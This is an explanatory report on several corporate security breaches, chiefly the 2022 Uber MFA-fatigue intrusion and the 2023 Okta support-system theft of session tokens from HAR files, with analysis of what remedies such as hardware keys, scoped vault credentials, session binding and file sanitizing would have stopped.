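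Coinbase, like Okta, faced questions about how long it took to disclose its breach. *Coinbase Knew About the Recently Disclosed Data Leak Since January* (Shome, 2025) relays a Reuters report that the company knew of the leak about four months before it told the public. Coinbase cut ties with the TaskUs staff involved and tightened its controls. TaskUs was later sued and asked the court to dismiss the case (Weiss, 2025). In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced that a former support agent had been arrested in India (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025).

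That same month a single contractor improperly viewed the data of about 30 Coinbase customers. Bright Defense's *Coinbase Data Breach* notes that the support screen in the leaked images included dates of birth, phone numbers and wallet balances. The incident was far smaller than the first, but a single screen gave a support worker enough information to impersonate Coinbase convincingly or identify the richest customers.

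### Support staff as targets in 2026

Bringing support work in-house does not remove the risk. In April 2026 Kraken, another cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals were trying to extort it after two incidents (Kharif, 2026, *Kraken Crypto Exchange Says Criminal Group Claims Access to Some Customer Data*). Both involved members of Kraken's own support team, and together they exposed about 2,000 accounts, or 0.02% of its clients (The Deep Dive, *Kraken Refuses to Pay Extortionists After Insiders Leaked Client Data*). Criminals now recruit employees in many industries, and *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a market for insider access, which is used to commit fraud, take over accounts and divert shipments.

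The closest parallel to the Sitel intrusion is a breach at the streaming service Crunchyroll in March 2026. A hacker claimed to have infected an outsourced support agent's computer with malware and used the agent's Okta login to reach Crunchyroll's systems, according to TechRepublic's *Nearly 7M Email Addresses Exposed in Crunchyroll Third-Party Breach* (2026). The hacker also claimed to have taken 8 million support tickets containing 6.8 million different email addresses. Crunchyroll confirmed less, saying that the exposed information was mainly support-ticket data and that the incident involved an outside supplier (PiunikaWeb, 2026). If the hacker's account is right, the weak point was again a contractor's computer, though this time Okta was only the login service.

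Criminals can still deceive support agents without paying them or infecting their computers. In 2026 a hacker stole the personal data of more than six million people from the Dutch telecoms company Odido by phoning a support agent and capturing the agent's login on a fake page. Whittaker (2026) reports in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's* that Dutch police have released a reconstruction of the call with the hacker's real voice, hoping someone will recognise it.

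## Uber, September 2022: repeated login prompts and a password to the vault

In January 2022, a support engineer at Sitel did not accept an MFA prompt set off by hackers, and the login failed. Eight months later, a contractor at the ride-hailing company Uber also turned down an unexpected prompt, but the prompts kept coming and the contractor eventually approved one. The Uber hacker says he then found a script on the company's internal network containing an administrator's password for its vault, and used it to collect passwords to many other systems.

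Uber has confirmed that the login prompt was approved and that the hacker gained elevated permissions. The evidence for the script and the vault password is weaker because it comes from messages and screenshots that the hacker shared with security researchers at the time.

### An hour of prompts

Uber says in its *Security update* (2022), posted in instalments between 15 and 19 September, that malware on the contractor's personal device exposed their Uber password, and that the hacker probably then bought it on the dark web. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes "initial access brokers", criminals who collect working logins, sometimes with malware, and sell them to others.

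According to early reports, the hacker tricked an employee into revealing the password. The security company Wallarm notes that another firm, Group-IB, explained the first entry differently, based on screenshots that showed the downloads bar of the hacker's browser. Such screenshots may help explain how he got a password, but not how he got past MFA.

The hacker used the password to try to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. According to VICE's *The Uber Hack Shows Push Notification 2FA Has a Downside*, the hacker said he also contacted the contractor on WhatsApp, claiming to work in Uber's IT department and saying the contractor needed to let him in. After about an hour, the contractor approved a request. Uber confirms the repeated requests but does not mention WhatsApp.

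An Associated Press report in WHYY's *After serious breach, Uber says services operational* gives a slightly different account, in which the hacker bombarded the target with text messages and obtained a login code. Uber's version is better supported because the company could check its own login records and the AP story appeared only a day after the breach.

The WhatsApp message is plausible because other attackers did the same. The Board found a few cases in which hackers posed as help-desk staff in chat messages and urged employees to approve prompts. It also heard that some attackers sent prompts late at night. In *Uber's hacker irritated his way into its network*, the security writer Cluley quotes a Lapsus$ chat recommending that attackers "call the employee 100 times at 1am while he is trying to sleep". A message from "IT" makes prompts that might otherwise look like an attack seem like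 a fault that the employee can fix by pressing a button.

The hacker may have needed the contractor to approve only one login prompt. Bill Demirkapi, the researcher who had published the leaked Sitel timeline, said the approved prompt had let the hacker register his own device for MFA, which would have allowed him to approve later prompts himself. Uber has not confirmed this.

### The script on the file share

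The login gave the hacker access to Uber's VPN and through it to the internal network. According to the messages quoted in Dark Reading's *Attacker Apparently Didn't Have to Breach a Single System to Pwn Uber*, he scanned the network and found a file share, a folder on a server that other computers can open. The share held scripts written in PowerShell, a Microsoft language for automating administrative tasks. One script contained the username and password for an administrator account in Thycotic, Uber's PAM system.

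He said this login let him "extract secrets for all services". His examples, reproduced in Help Net Security's *Uber hacked, attacker tears through the company's systems* (2022), included AWS, Google's office programs, the MFA service Duo, the identity provider OneLogin and "DA", which probably means the domain administrator's account for Uber's Windows computers. The secrets for Duo and OneLogin could have been especially useful, because someone who administers both services can, in principle, register a new phone for an employee and then log in as that employee.

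Sophos' *Uber has been hacked, boasts hacker* describes the share as an open directory that a regular user could read. Wallarm says any Uber employee could have found the password, but that may be an overstatement. Sam Curry, a security engineer who communicated with the hacker, told Dark Reading that the first victim worked in incident response, where staff usually have access to more tools than their colleagues. Uber says only that the victim was a contractor. If Curry is right, the folder might have been closed to most employees, but it was still a poor place to keep a vault administrator's password.

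Uber said little about this stage, only that the hacker went from the contractor's account to "several other employee accounts", which ultimately gave him elevated permissions in a number of tools. Passwords from a vault would explain how he did that, but so would other methods. *A few thoughts about Uber's breach*, by the security blogger Cendyne (2022), listed Uber's statement under "officially" and the script under "allegedly".

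### What the hacker opened

The hacker's screenshots and the researchers who saw them suggest that he could administer much of Uber's internal technology. Uber has confirmed some of this access.

| System | Access reported at the time | What Uber confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace (email and documents) | Administrator rights | Elevated permissions |
| Slack (staff messaging) | Access to the company's workspace | Elevated permissions and the download of some messages |
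| AWS and Google Cloud (rented servers and storage) | Full administrator rights | Only that it had found no access to customer data there |
| Windows network and VMware vSphere (virtual servers) | Full administrator rights | Nothing specific |
| SentinelOne (security software on computers) | Access to the management console | Nothing specific |
| HackerOne (reports of security flaws) | Administrator access | Access to the dashboard |
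| Financial dashboards | Access | Access to a tool for managing some invoices |

The security software matters because it can also be an administrator's tool. Demirkapi pointed out that such products can let incident responders open a command line on employees' computers. An intruder with the same access could run commands on those computers and see what the defenders see.

Outside researchers use HackerOne to report security flaws to companies, often for a reward. TechRadar's *Uber confirms it was hit by major cyberattack* relays a source's claim that the hacker downloaded all of Uber's reports before losing access. Uber says it had fixed every flaw described in the reports he could open, and both statements may be true. If some of the flaws had not been fixed, the reports would have given him, or anyone he sold them to, a list of ways back in.

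Uber said it had seen no access to the systems that run its apps, to users' accounts, or to the databases holding card numbers, bank details and trip histories. It had also found no changes to its code. The known losses were the Slack messages and some information from the invoice tool. But Corbin Leo, one of the researchers who chatted with the hacker, told the AP that the screenshots showed access to cloud servers where Uber keeps customer data such as driver's licences.

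These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an administrator may have access to a storage folder without ever opening it. Uber's assurance depends on records of what the hacker opened, and Uber gave it four days after the breach, while it was still investigating. At Ubiquiti, Nickolas Sharp had used administrator rights in AWS to shorten how long such records were kept. Uber did not explain how it had ruled out similar tampering, although nothing public suggests that this hacker tried it.

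He made little effort to hide. He announced the breach in a company-wide Slack channel, where some staff took it for a joke, according to Cluley. He also said Uber's drivers deserved more pay, and changed a network setting so that some internal sites showed employees a graphic image. Uber says its security monitoring identified the problem quickly, but has not said whether the monitoring raised an alarm before the Slack message. A quieter intruder might have gone unnoticed for much longer, since Sophos gives a median of 34 days for attacks without ransomware.

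Uber put its loss at about $2.8 million, according to a Bloomberg article on the later trial in Insurance Journal (2023). The article also says the hacker's taunts forced Uber to shut down "the entire application" for a time, but Uber says all its public services kept running and only some internal tools went offline. A separate incident in December 2022 leaked details of 77,000 Uber employees (SiliconANGLE, 2022). The person who posted them mentioned Lapsus$, but there was no other sign of a connection.

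### What the London trial established

On 22 September 2022, a week after the breach, police arrested 17-year-old Arion Kurtaj in the budget hotel in Oxfordshire where they had placed him for his own safety while he was on bail over earlier hacks. His bail conditions barred him from having a smartphone, but officers found an iPhone in the bed.

Psychiatrists assessed Kurtaj, who is autistic, as unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had committed the alleged acts, not whether he was guilty of a crime. In August 2023 it found that he had committed all twelve, including the Uber hack, as William reported in *Teen hacked Uber and Revolut during cyber crime spree, jury finds*. That December a judge gave him an indefinite hospital order, according to the City of London Police.

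In *Arion Kurtaj v R* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that the jury should not have heard about Kurtaj's earlier hacking convictions, because nobody had assessed whether he was fit to plead guilty to them. It upheld the jury's findings anyway because the rest of the case was very strong.

The courts established who hacked Uber, but not publicly how he did it. A witness from Uber gave the jury a report on the attack, which the trial judge allowed as evidence and which may describe the route in detail. The Court of Appeal's judgment does not mention a script or a vault. The appeal concerned which evidence was admissible, so the court did not need to describe the route.

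The hacker's story is still probably true. It explains how a contractor's login led to so many unrelated systems. Uber also changed the keys to many internal services, which it would have had to do if the vault's contents were stolen, though it might have done so as a precaution. And a hacker looking for attention had little reason to say he used a password left in a file if he had used a more impressive exploit.

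### Remedies for MFA fatigue

An attacker with an employee's password can send hundreds of login prompts in a short time, according to CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022). The simplest remedy is to limit the number of prompts and lock the account after a few refusals. But anyone with the password could then lock the employee out, so a lock works best when someone also investigates the refusals.

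A refused prompt is a useful warning. The login system checks the password before it sends a prompt, so a prompt that the employee did not start may mean that somebody else has the password. CISA advises organisations to train staff to report such prompts, and to investigate each refusal. Okta suspended the engineer's account after the refused prompt at Sitel. Uber's contractor refused prompts for an hour, which was enough time to reset the password if somebody was watching. Uber has not said whether the refusals alerted anyone.

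With number matching, repeated prompts alone would not have worked, however tired the contractor was, because the contractor could not see the number on the hacker's screen. Number matching protects much less well against deception. If the WhatsApp story is right, the hacker could have included the number in his message.

A hardware key removes the prompt. When an employee registers one with a site, the key creates a pair of linked numbers. It keeps one secret and gives the site the other, which can check signatures but not produce them. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, the browser adds the page's address, and the key signs the result when the user touches it. To log in at Uber, the hacker would have needed the contractor's key plugged into, or held near, the computer the hacker was using, so sending repeated prompts to the contractor's phone would not have worked.

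CISA notes that FIDO, the protocol behind these keys, also blocks a login attempted through a fake website. It therefore stops a relay like the one at Twitter. The browser reports the fake site's address, so the key cannot produce a signature that the real site will accept. Number matching and one-time codes do not stop this kind of relay.

Hardware keys still leave other ways in, such as persuading a company's help desk to replace a key. Prosecutors said Kurtaj got into the video-game company Rockstar Games the day after the Uber breach by posing as someone who had lost or forgotten a password. The device enrolled in that attack was the same model as the iPhone police later seized.

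Cost and old software also slow the move to phishing-resistant MFA. CISA acknowledges that some systems do not support it and that organisations may be unable to train and equip everyone at once. It suggests starting with groups such as help-desk staff and system administrators. That is sensible, but a contractor with an ordinary account might have been among the last to receive a hardware key. A key also would not have protected the password in the script unless the vault had required one too.

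### The first secret

Suppose a script creates accounts for new employees every night, which requires a Windows administrator's password. Writing that password into the script would expose it to everyone who can read the file, so the company stores it in a vault and has the script fetch it when needed. Because the vault can't release the password to just anyone, the script needs a credential of its own to log in.

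If this credential were stored in a second vault, the script would need another credential to log in there. Encrypting it doesn't help much either, because the script then needs the decryption key. And when a script runs at night, nobody is there to approve its login. Engineers call this the first-secret problem. The easy solution is to write the vault login into the script, as someone at Uber apparently did.

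The most thorough solution is for the platform that runs the script to confirm the script's identity, so that the script contains no password for an intruder to copy. A cloud provider knows which customer's machine it started and what role the customer assigned to it. A program on that machine can request a signed token from the provider, and the vault checks the signature before releasing anything. Windows networks have a similar feature, managed service accounts, in which the network sets and changes an account's password so that nobody has to write it down.

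An intruder who can run commands on the machine can still request the same token. If he can edit the script, he can run his own commands under its identity, so a file share that anyone can write to remains dangerous even with no passwords on it. The platform's administrators can assign the identity to any machine. The method does not cover a script on an employee's laptop or an old server that the platform does not manage.

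Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen credential works. If a token expires after fifteen minutes, a copy left in a forgotten file soon becomes useless. But the script needs a new token for each run, and it needs a long-lived secret to get one unless the platform verifies the script's identity. Expiry also does little against an intruder who is already on the machine, because he can get a new token whenever the script can.

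A narrow scope limits what the credential can open. The script in the example needs to read only one entry in the vault. By the hacker's account, Uber's script contained the login of an administrator who could read everything. Such a login is tempting to use because it never fails for lack of permission. If the login had covered only one entry, the hacker would have obtained one password. That password could still be powerful, such as the domain administrator's, and the company would then also have to reduce that account's rights.

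At Uber, limiting what the script's account could read would probably have made the most difference for the least work, because it would have contained the damage even with the password still in the file. Giving scripts an identity issued by the platform is a better long-term solution, since it removes the password that people keep leaving in files. The two measures work well together, because a script that can prove its identity should still be able to read only what it needs.

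### The vault as a single point of failure

CyberArk's *Unpacking the Uber Breach* argues that the turning point was the hardcoded credential, not the MFA trick. CyberArk sells a competing PAM system, so it had a commercial reason to emphasize a breach at a rival's customer. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed passwords and keys, also calls the credential the critical weakness. Their argument is sound if the hacker's story is true, because without the vault login he would have had only a contractor's access and whatever else he could find.

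A vault is still much safer than the scattered files it replaces. The danger comes from a login that can read all of it.

A company can reduce this risk by separating the people who run the vault from those who may read its contents. A vault administrator can install updates and make backups without seeing the domain administrator's password. The hacker's description of the breach implies that a username and password were enough to log in to Uber's vault as an administrator. Requiring a hardware key for that role would have made the script's password useless on its own. It would also have broken the script, so somebody would have had to give it a more suitable login.

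Some secrets should not share a vault with ordinary passwords, especially the credentials that control the identity provider and the MFA service, because the company relies on those services to shut an intruder out. It could store these credentials separately and require two people to approve their release. This would cause delay in an emergency, and the company would need a break-glass copy in case the vault itself fails.

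Vault access should also be easier to monitor than Snowden's file transfers were, because few people or programs have a reason to fetch the secrets for the Windows network, email, cloud servers and MFA in one session. An alert for that pattern would produce few false alarms, though a fast intruder might have copied everything before anyone responded.

After such a theft, the company must change every secret the intruder could have read, and each change can break a program that still uses the old secret. These precautions help little if an attacker exploits a flaw in the privileged-access product itself, as happened at BeyondTrust.

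### What Uber changed

Uber blocked the accounts it thought the hacker might have used, or made their owners reset their passwords. It disabled many internal tools, changed the keys to many services and froze its code to prevent hidden changes. Employees had to log in again as the tools came back. Taking the tools offline slightly affected customer support.

These were sensible emergency measures, because new keys make copied secrets useless and forcing new logins ends sessions that an intruder may still hold. For the longer term, Uber promised stronger MFA policies and closer monitoring of its internal systems, but did not say whether it would issue hardware keys. It announced nothing about passwords in scripts, open file shares or the rights of vault administrators. It may have dealt with these privately, but outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the weakness that apparently did the most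 damage.

Uber publicly acknowledged the 2022 breach on the day the hacker announced it, which was faster than it had disclosed an earlier one. After hackers took data on some 57 million people in 2016, Uber paid them $100,000 and kept the theft quiet, which led to a $148 million settlement in 2018.

### Exposed credentials since the breach

Hardcoded credentials have become more common since 2022. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub code in 2025. GitGuardian had found about 11 million in 2021. The 2025 count was 34% higher than the 2024 count, but the number of commits (saved changes to code) rose by 43%, so developers are not necessarily becoming more careless.

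Many of these secrets no longer work or never did. But in January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Automatic expiry would have disabled them even if their owners forgot to.

Uber's script was on an internal file share, which the public figures don't cover. GitGuardian found that companies' internal code repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain hardcoded secrets, presumably because people take less care when they expect only colleagues to read the code. About 28% of the incidents it recorded began outside code repositories, in programs such as Slack and Jira, where staff paste passwords when rushing to fix a problem.

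AI tools have added to the problem. GitGuardian counted about 1.28 million exposed keys for AI services in 2025, up 81% in a year. It also found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Popular MCP setup guides often recommend putting the key directly in the configuration file, as someone apparently did with the password in Uber's script.

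Cleaning up repositories and file shares also doesn't remove the secrets stored on individual machines. GitGuardian examined data from 6,943 machines compromised in a malware campaign called Shai-Hulud 2 and found 33,185 different secrets, or nearly five per machine. Most of the machines were servers that build and test software automatically, rather than employees' laptops. Such servers need credentials that work with nobody present.

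## Okta, autumn 2023: session tokens in customers' support files

From 28 September to 17 October 2023, intruders used an employee password to get into Okta's customer support system and read files that customers had sent in. They probably found the password in an employee's personal Google account. Some of the files contained session tokens, which the intruders used to take over administrators' sessions at five companies.

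In January 2022, hackers reached Okta's customers through a support engineer's tools, which could do little inside each customer's tenant. The 2023 intruders acted as the customers' own administrators, so the limits on Okta's support tools did not apply to them.

Three of the five companies, 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare, published their own accounts. All three sell security products and had a reason to stress how quickly they had caught the intruders, but their dates mostly agree with the timeline Okta published later. Okta did not name the intruders but told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that it believed it had seen them before.

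### What a HAR file records

If a customer's administrator gets an error when she opens the list of users in Okta's console, the cause may be her browser, her network or one faulty request among hundreds. Okta's support engineer can see none of these, but a HAR file lets the engineer step through everything the administrator's browser sent and received. According to Johnson in *Introducing HAR Sanitizer*, a browser can export this file with one click, while collecting the same information by hand would take dozens of steps.

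An invented and much shortened entry from such a file might look like this:

```
"request": {
  "method": "GET",
  "url": "/admin/users",
  "headers": [
    { "name": "User-Agent", "value": "Chrome/117" },
    { "name": "Cookie", "value": "session=8Kq2vXw91LmT" }
  ]
},
"response": { "status": 403 }
```

The engineer needs the last line, because 403 means the server refused the request. The session token is in the "Cookie" line, which may appear hundreds of times in a real file.

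After the attack, the password manager company 1Password tested whether the cookies in such a file were enough to take over a session. According to its *Security Incident report* (2023), an IT employee recorded a new HAR file, and the security team set a browser to use its cookies and repeated what the intruders had done.

### A service account in a personal browser profile

The intruders entered Okta's support system through a service account that could view and update customers' cases. Bradbury explains in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that an employee had signed in to Chrome on an Okta laptop with a personal Google profile, and the service account's username and password were saved in that Google account. Chrome can copy saved passwords to every device that uses the same profile, so the password could leave Okta's control without anyone deliberately sending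 it.

Bradbury thinks the intruders most likely compromised the employee's Google account or a personal device. This is an inference, because Okta found where someone had saved the password but did not report finding evidence of the theft.

Programs can't approve an MFA prompt, which may be why a password was enough to use the account. Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, quoted in a later KrebsOnSecurity article (2023), argued that Okta should still have limited the IP addresses that could connect and changed the account's credentials regularly. The address limit is the stronger suggestion, because a short list of permitted addresses would probably have shut the intruders out. Okta's first public notice, Bradbury's *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*, lists their addresses and notes that most belonged to commercial VPNs. Changing the credentials regularly would have helped only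 if Okta had done so after the password was saved and before the intruders used it.

The saved password also suggests that a person had been logging in with an account meant for software. Bradbury does not explain what the account was for or who was responsible for it. Such accounts are easy to neglect because no employee notices when one behaves oddly or loses access when one expires. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes attackers getting in through "the ghosts of past service accounts", which often have no clear owner and are not covered by the usual rules on passwords and MFA.

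DWP requires every privileged service account to have an owner. An owner could have decided whether anyone needed to log in to the account by hand. In *Protecting Administrative Sessions in Okta*, Winterford now advises customers to block manual logins to service accounts and allow them temporarily for maintenance, after a formal request. He warns that the block does not cover connections made by programs, so a thief may still be able to use a stolen credential through such a connection.

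### What the customers saw

The intruders reached 1Password first. Early on Friday 29 September, they used the session of an IT employee who had sent Okta a HAR file. Okta blocked them from opening the employee's dashboard, but they then edited and activated a connection between 1Password's Okta tenant and Google. Such a connection makes Okta accept logins that another identity provider has authenticated, so an attacker who controls that provider can log in as any employee, even after the stolen session has ended.

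Next, the intruders requested a list of administrators. Okta emailed the employee about the request, and the employee, who had not made it, alerted the security team. Without that email, the intruders might have gone unnoticed for much longer, because some of their other actions, such as viewing groups of users, left no log entries. They came back early on Monday 2 October to use the Google connection, but 1Password had removed it. Three weeks later, Canahuati (2023) told customers in *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* that the company had found no access to its users' data.

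1Password could not work out how the intruders had obtained the session. Okta's logs showed no one opening the HAR file before the attack. The security team downloaded the file from the support case to check that a download would appear in the logs, and it did. This result probably misled them, because the intruders had opened files by another route. On 19 October 1Password's leading theory was still malware on the employee's laptop, although a scan had found none.

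BeyondTrust, which sells privileged-access software and would suffer a more damaging breach of its own a year later, had more evidence. On 2 October, an Okta support agent asked a BeyondTrust administrator for a HAR file. Within 30 minutes of the administrator uploading it, according to BeyondTrust (2023), someone using an IP address in Malaysia tried to open the company's Okta admin console with that administrator's session.

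The administrator used phishing-resistant MFA, but it did not help because the cookie came from a session that was already logged in. BeyondTrust allowed access to the console only from managed devices, which kept the intruders out, and a further check blocked them from the main dashboard. But the same cookie worked on Okta's application programming interface (API), which programs use to send commands to the service, and the managed-device rule did not apply there. The intruders used the API to create an account called "svc_network_backup", a name chosen to resemble the company's real service accounts. A company that keeps no list of its service accounts could miss such an account for months.

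BeyondTrust's monitoring raised alerts about several of these actions, including a session in a new location with no prior login. Its staff disabled the new account before anyone used it. They could rule out a fake login page as the source of the token because the administrator used MFA. The recent HAR file upload stood out because the company rarely produced such files. By 3 October they had concluded that the leak was probably at Okta, and they asked Okta's support staff to involve the security team.

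On 18 October, Cloudflare, which runs a large network that protects and speeds up websites, discovered an attack. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) write in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the intruders had taken an administrator's token from a support ticket and compromised two employees' accounts in the company's Okta tenant. Cloudflare contained them before they reached customer data or its production network. It detected the attack more than 24 hours before Okta notified it of the breach, and had contacted Okta before that notice arrived. The company did not explain which signal revealed the intruders.

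### Why Okta missed the downloads

| Date, 2023 | Customers | Okta |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 1Password reports suspicious activity | Suspects malware or phishing at 1Password |
| 2 October | BeyondTrust reports an attack | Begins meetings that continue until 11 October |
| 12 and 13 October | A third customer reports an attack; BeyondTrust supplies an IP address | Searches its logs for the address |
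| 16 and 17 October | | Finds and disables the service account; revokes the session tokens it knows about |
| 18 October | Cloudflare detects an attack | Warns a fourth customer; finds a gap in its logs |
| 19 October | | Revokes more tokens, identifies Cloudflare as the fifth target and alerts all customers |

Okta's first theory was reasonable while it had only one report, since attackers often steal sessions through malware on a customer's laptop. The theory became harder to defend three days later, when a second security company described another stolen administrator session. Charlotte Wylie, Okta's deputy security chief, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company initially did not believe BeyondTrust's alert resulted from a breach of Okta's own systems.

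Okta was investigating during those two weeks, but it was looking at the wrong log entries. In its support system, opening a customer's file from the support case produced one type of log event, tied to that file, while opening it through the Files tab produced another type, with a different record number. Okta's investigators checked the logs linked to support cases, but the intruders had used the Files tab.

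With the IP address from BeyondTrust, the investigators could search for the intruder's activity regardless of how a file had been opened. That search led them to the missing events and, on 16 October, to the service account. They might have found the account sooner if, in the first week, they had taken the intruders' addresses from the two customers' Okta logs and searched the support system for them. A company can find this kind of logging gap before an attack by opening a test file in every available way and checking which log entries appear.

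A second gap arose because Okta had not yet received the support system's logs for the intruders' last hours of access when it revoked tokens on 17 October. The complete logs revealed more downloaded files, and Okta revoked the tokens in those on 19 October. This delay probably explains how the intruders could use a Cloudflare token on 18 October, a day after losing the service account. Zaman and colleagues had concluded that the intruders were still inside Okta's support system that day, but they could have used a token from a file they had already downloaded. Okta could have avoided the problem by immediately revoking every token in all recent HAR files, though some administrators would have had to log in again.

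### From 134 customers to nearly all of them

In early November Okta reported that the intruders had accessed files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of the total. On 29 November it added that they had also downloaded a report listing the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used the support system. According to *Okta reveals additional attackers' activities in October 2023 Breach* (Paganini, 2023), they ran the report at 15:06 UTC on 28 September, the first day of the intrusion.

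Okta had seen the report in its logs but misjudged what was in it. In an explanation quoted by The Record, the company said that when investigators recreated the reports the intruders had run, one came out smaller than the file in the logs. The intruders had removed the report's standard filters, and once the investigators did the same, the sizes roughly matched. CS Hub's *IOTW* notes that the November review also found other reports and support cases that the intruders had accessed.

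The headline of Axios' *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023) is accurate, but the two figures describe different losses. The 1% refers to the 134 customers whose support files were exposed. The intruders hijacked a session at five of them. The other customers on the November list lost mostly contact details. Okta's customers in two high-security US government environments were not on the list because they used a separate support system. KrebsOnSecurity reports that nearly 97% of the people listed had only their name and email address exposed, while Paganini gives 99.6%. For the rest, the list also included details such as phone numbers, job roles or the date of their last password change.

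The list could help attackers, even though names and work email addresses are seldom secret, because many of the people on it were Okta administrators. A caller like those who deceived Twitter's staff would otherwise have to find out who they were. Weeks earlier, attackers had persuaded employees of the casino companies MGM Resorts and Caesars to reset MFA for Okta administrator accounts. FINRA's *Potential Phishing Attacks Related to Okta Customer Support System* warned financial firms about the same danger. Okta also disclosed that 6% of its customers, more than 1,000 companies, had administrators without MFA, whose accounts could be taken over with a single successful phishing email.

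When Okta closed the investigation, it announced that Stroz Friedberg, a forensics firm it had hired, had found no malicious activity beyond what Okta had already reported. Okta gave the firm's report to customers and partners.

### What the remedies would have stopped

Disabling the service account ended the intruders' access to the support system. It did not stop them from using files they had already downloaded, as the attack on Cloudflare the next day showed, and it did not protect other service accounts.

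Okta also configured Chrome on its laptops to refuse personal Google profiles. If it had done so earlier, the password would probably not have reached the employee's Google account. But the setting does not stop someone from pasting a password into a personal note or a script, and it does not limit what a stolen password can access. Okta also introduced better monitoring of the support system, which could have shortened the intrusion had it been in place and covered the Files tab.

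Tying administrators' sessions to a network location would have helped the five customers more. At login, Okta records the autonomous system number (ASN), which identifies a network run by one operator, such as an internet provider or hosting company. If a later request comes from a different ASN, Okta ends the session. The check applies to the API as well as the console, so it would probably have blocked the route the intruders used at BeyondTrust. Okta first made the feature optional, then turned it on for everyone after more than 9,000 tenants had adopted it.

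An attacker can still pass the check by renting a connection from the victim's provider. Okta therefore added a stricter version that ties the session to a single IP address, but it makes administrators log in again when they switch from office Wi-Fi to a phone connection. Neither version helps if malware sends its requests from the administrator's own computer. Neither would have stopped the theft of names and email addresses, which did not involve a customer's session.

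Okta made other changes to limit the use of a stolen session. By default, administrators' sessions now end after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes without activity. The 12-hour limit would not have helped BeyondTrust, where the intruders arrived within half an hour, but the 15-minute limit might have stopped them if the administrator had finished working. Customers can also require a fresh login before critical changes in the console, such as activating another identity provider. That would have blocked the change at 1Password, but perhaps not the new account at BeyondTrust, because the intruders created it through the API.

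The best evidence for network restrictions comes from a later attack. In August 2025 hackers stole tokens from Salesloft Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support cases. The attack affected more than 700 organisations. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the hackers also tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce account, but the attempt failed because they connected from an address that was not on Okta's list of allowed addresses. Such lists take work to maintain, and CyberScoop notes that they need information and support from every supplier involved.

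Binding a cookie to the device would avoid the dependence on addresses. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* describes how Chrome does this. At login, the browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys and stores the private key in secure hardware if the computer has it. The session cookie expires quickly, and Chrome must prove that it holds the private key to get a new one. A cookie copied from a HAR file would therefore soon stop working, though a fast intruder might use it first. Websites have to add support for the feature. It reached Chrome on Windows in April 2026, according to *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026). It is now on by default for Google Workspace customers, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026).

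### Cleaning the files

Removing the session tokens from HAR files before upload would have prevented the hijackings without any change to passwords or networks. Okta's first notice recommended that customers do this themselves. In a WIRED article quoted in Barnes Tech's *Okta suffers another breach*, former NSA hacker Jake Williams called it "absurd" to hold customers responsible for cleaning files that Okta had requested. His criticism was fair, because an administrator with a broken console is unlikely to spend an hour searching thousands of lines for secrets.

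Okta has since automated the removal of sensitive values from HAR files. Okta's *Sanitizing HTTP Traces* explains that the software runs when a customer attaches a file to a case, before the file leaves the customer's side. It replaces most cookies with part of a hash, a scrambled value that engineers can use to check whether two cookies match but not to log in. It also strips the signature from other login tokens, so engineers can still read them but servers will reject them. The software can miss a password if the form field has an unusual name, and it does not try to remove information about users.

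Browsers and company networks can now help keep session tokens out of support files sent to other suppliers too. Chromium's *Export sanitized HARs by default* describes a change to the software behind Chrome. Exported files now leave out cookies and authorisation headers unless the user turns on a setting. Cloudflare's *Detect and sanitize HAR files* (2026) describes a filter that blocks uploads of uncleaned files or sends the user to a cleaning tool.

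Engineers can't diagnose some faults from a cleaned file, especially login faults. The software company Posit's support page *What is a HAR file?* tells customers how to turn Chrome's setting back on, because its engineers need the missing headers in most cases. A customer who must send such a file can still end the recorded session straight afterwards, as the University of Alaska's *Generate a HAR file for Troubleshooting* recommends. The engineer can still read the recording, but an intruder who finds the token later can't use it.

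Cleaning HAR files also misses the secrets that customers type into support cases. After the Salesloft Drift attack, Cloudflare (2025) searched the stolen text of its support cases and found 104 API keys that worked or had once worked, although it had never required customers to send any.

### Cloudflare's unrotated credentials

Cloudflare's October 2023 account described the attack as contained, but some of the credentials the intruders had obtained through the Okta breach still worked. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas later disclosed in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare had meant to replace all the leaked credentials. Out of thousands, it missed one access token and three service accounts, because staff wrongly believed they were unused.

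An intruder began testing these credentials on 14 November, and failed to get into Cloudflare's Okta tenant or customer dashboard but did get into an isolated cloud account. The next day the intruder got through Cloudflare's gateway with the token, which belonged to a connection with an outside supplier. The intruder then used one of the service accounts to open the company's internal wiki and its Jira database of bugs and tasks. That account belonged to the connection with another supplier, Smartsheet, and had administrator rights in Jira.

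The intruder searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token". They opened 202 of its 194,100 pages and 36 of more than two million Jira tickets. Some of the tickets they opened were about MFA bypass, secret rotation and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

On 16 November the intruder used the Smartsheet account to create what looked like an ordinary employee's account, in case Cloudflare closed the first way in. Six days later, the intruder installed Sliver, a tool for controlling a machine remotely, on the server that ran Jira. The intruder also viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to that server. Cloudflare could not tell whether the copies had left its network, so it assumed they had. The intruder's attempts to reach a machine in a new data centre in São Paulo failed.

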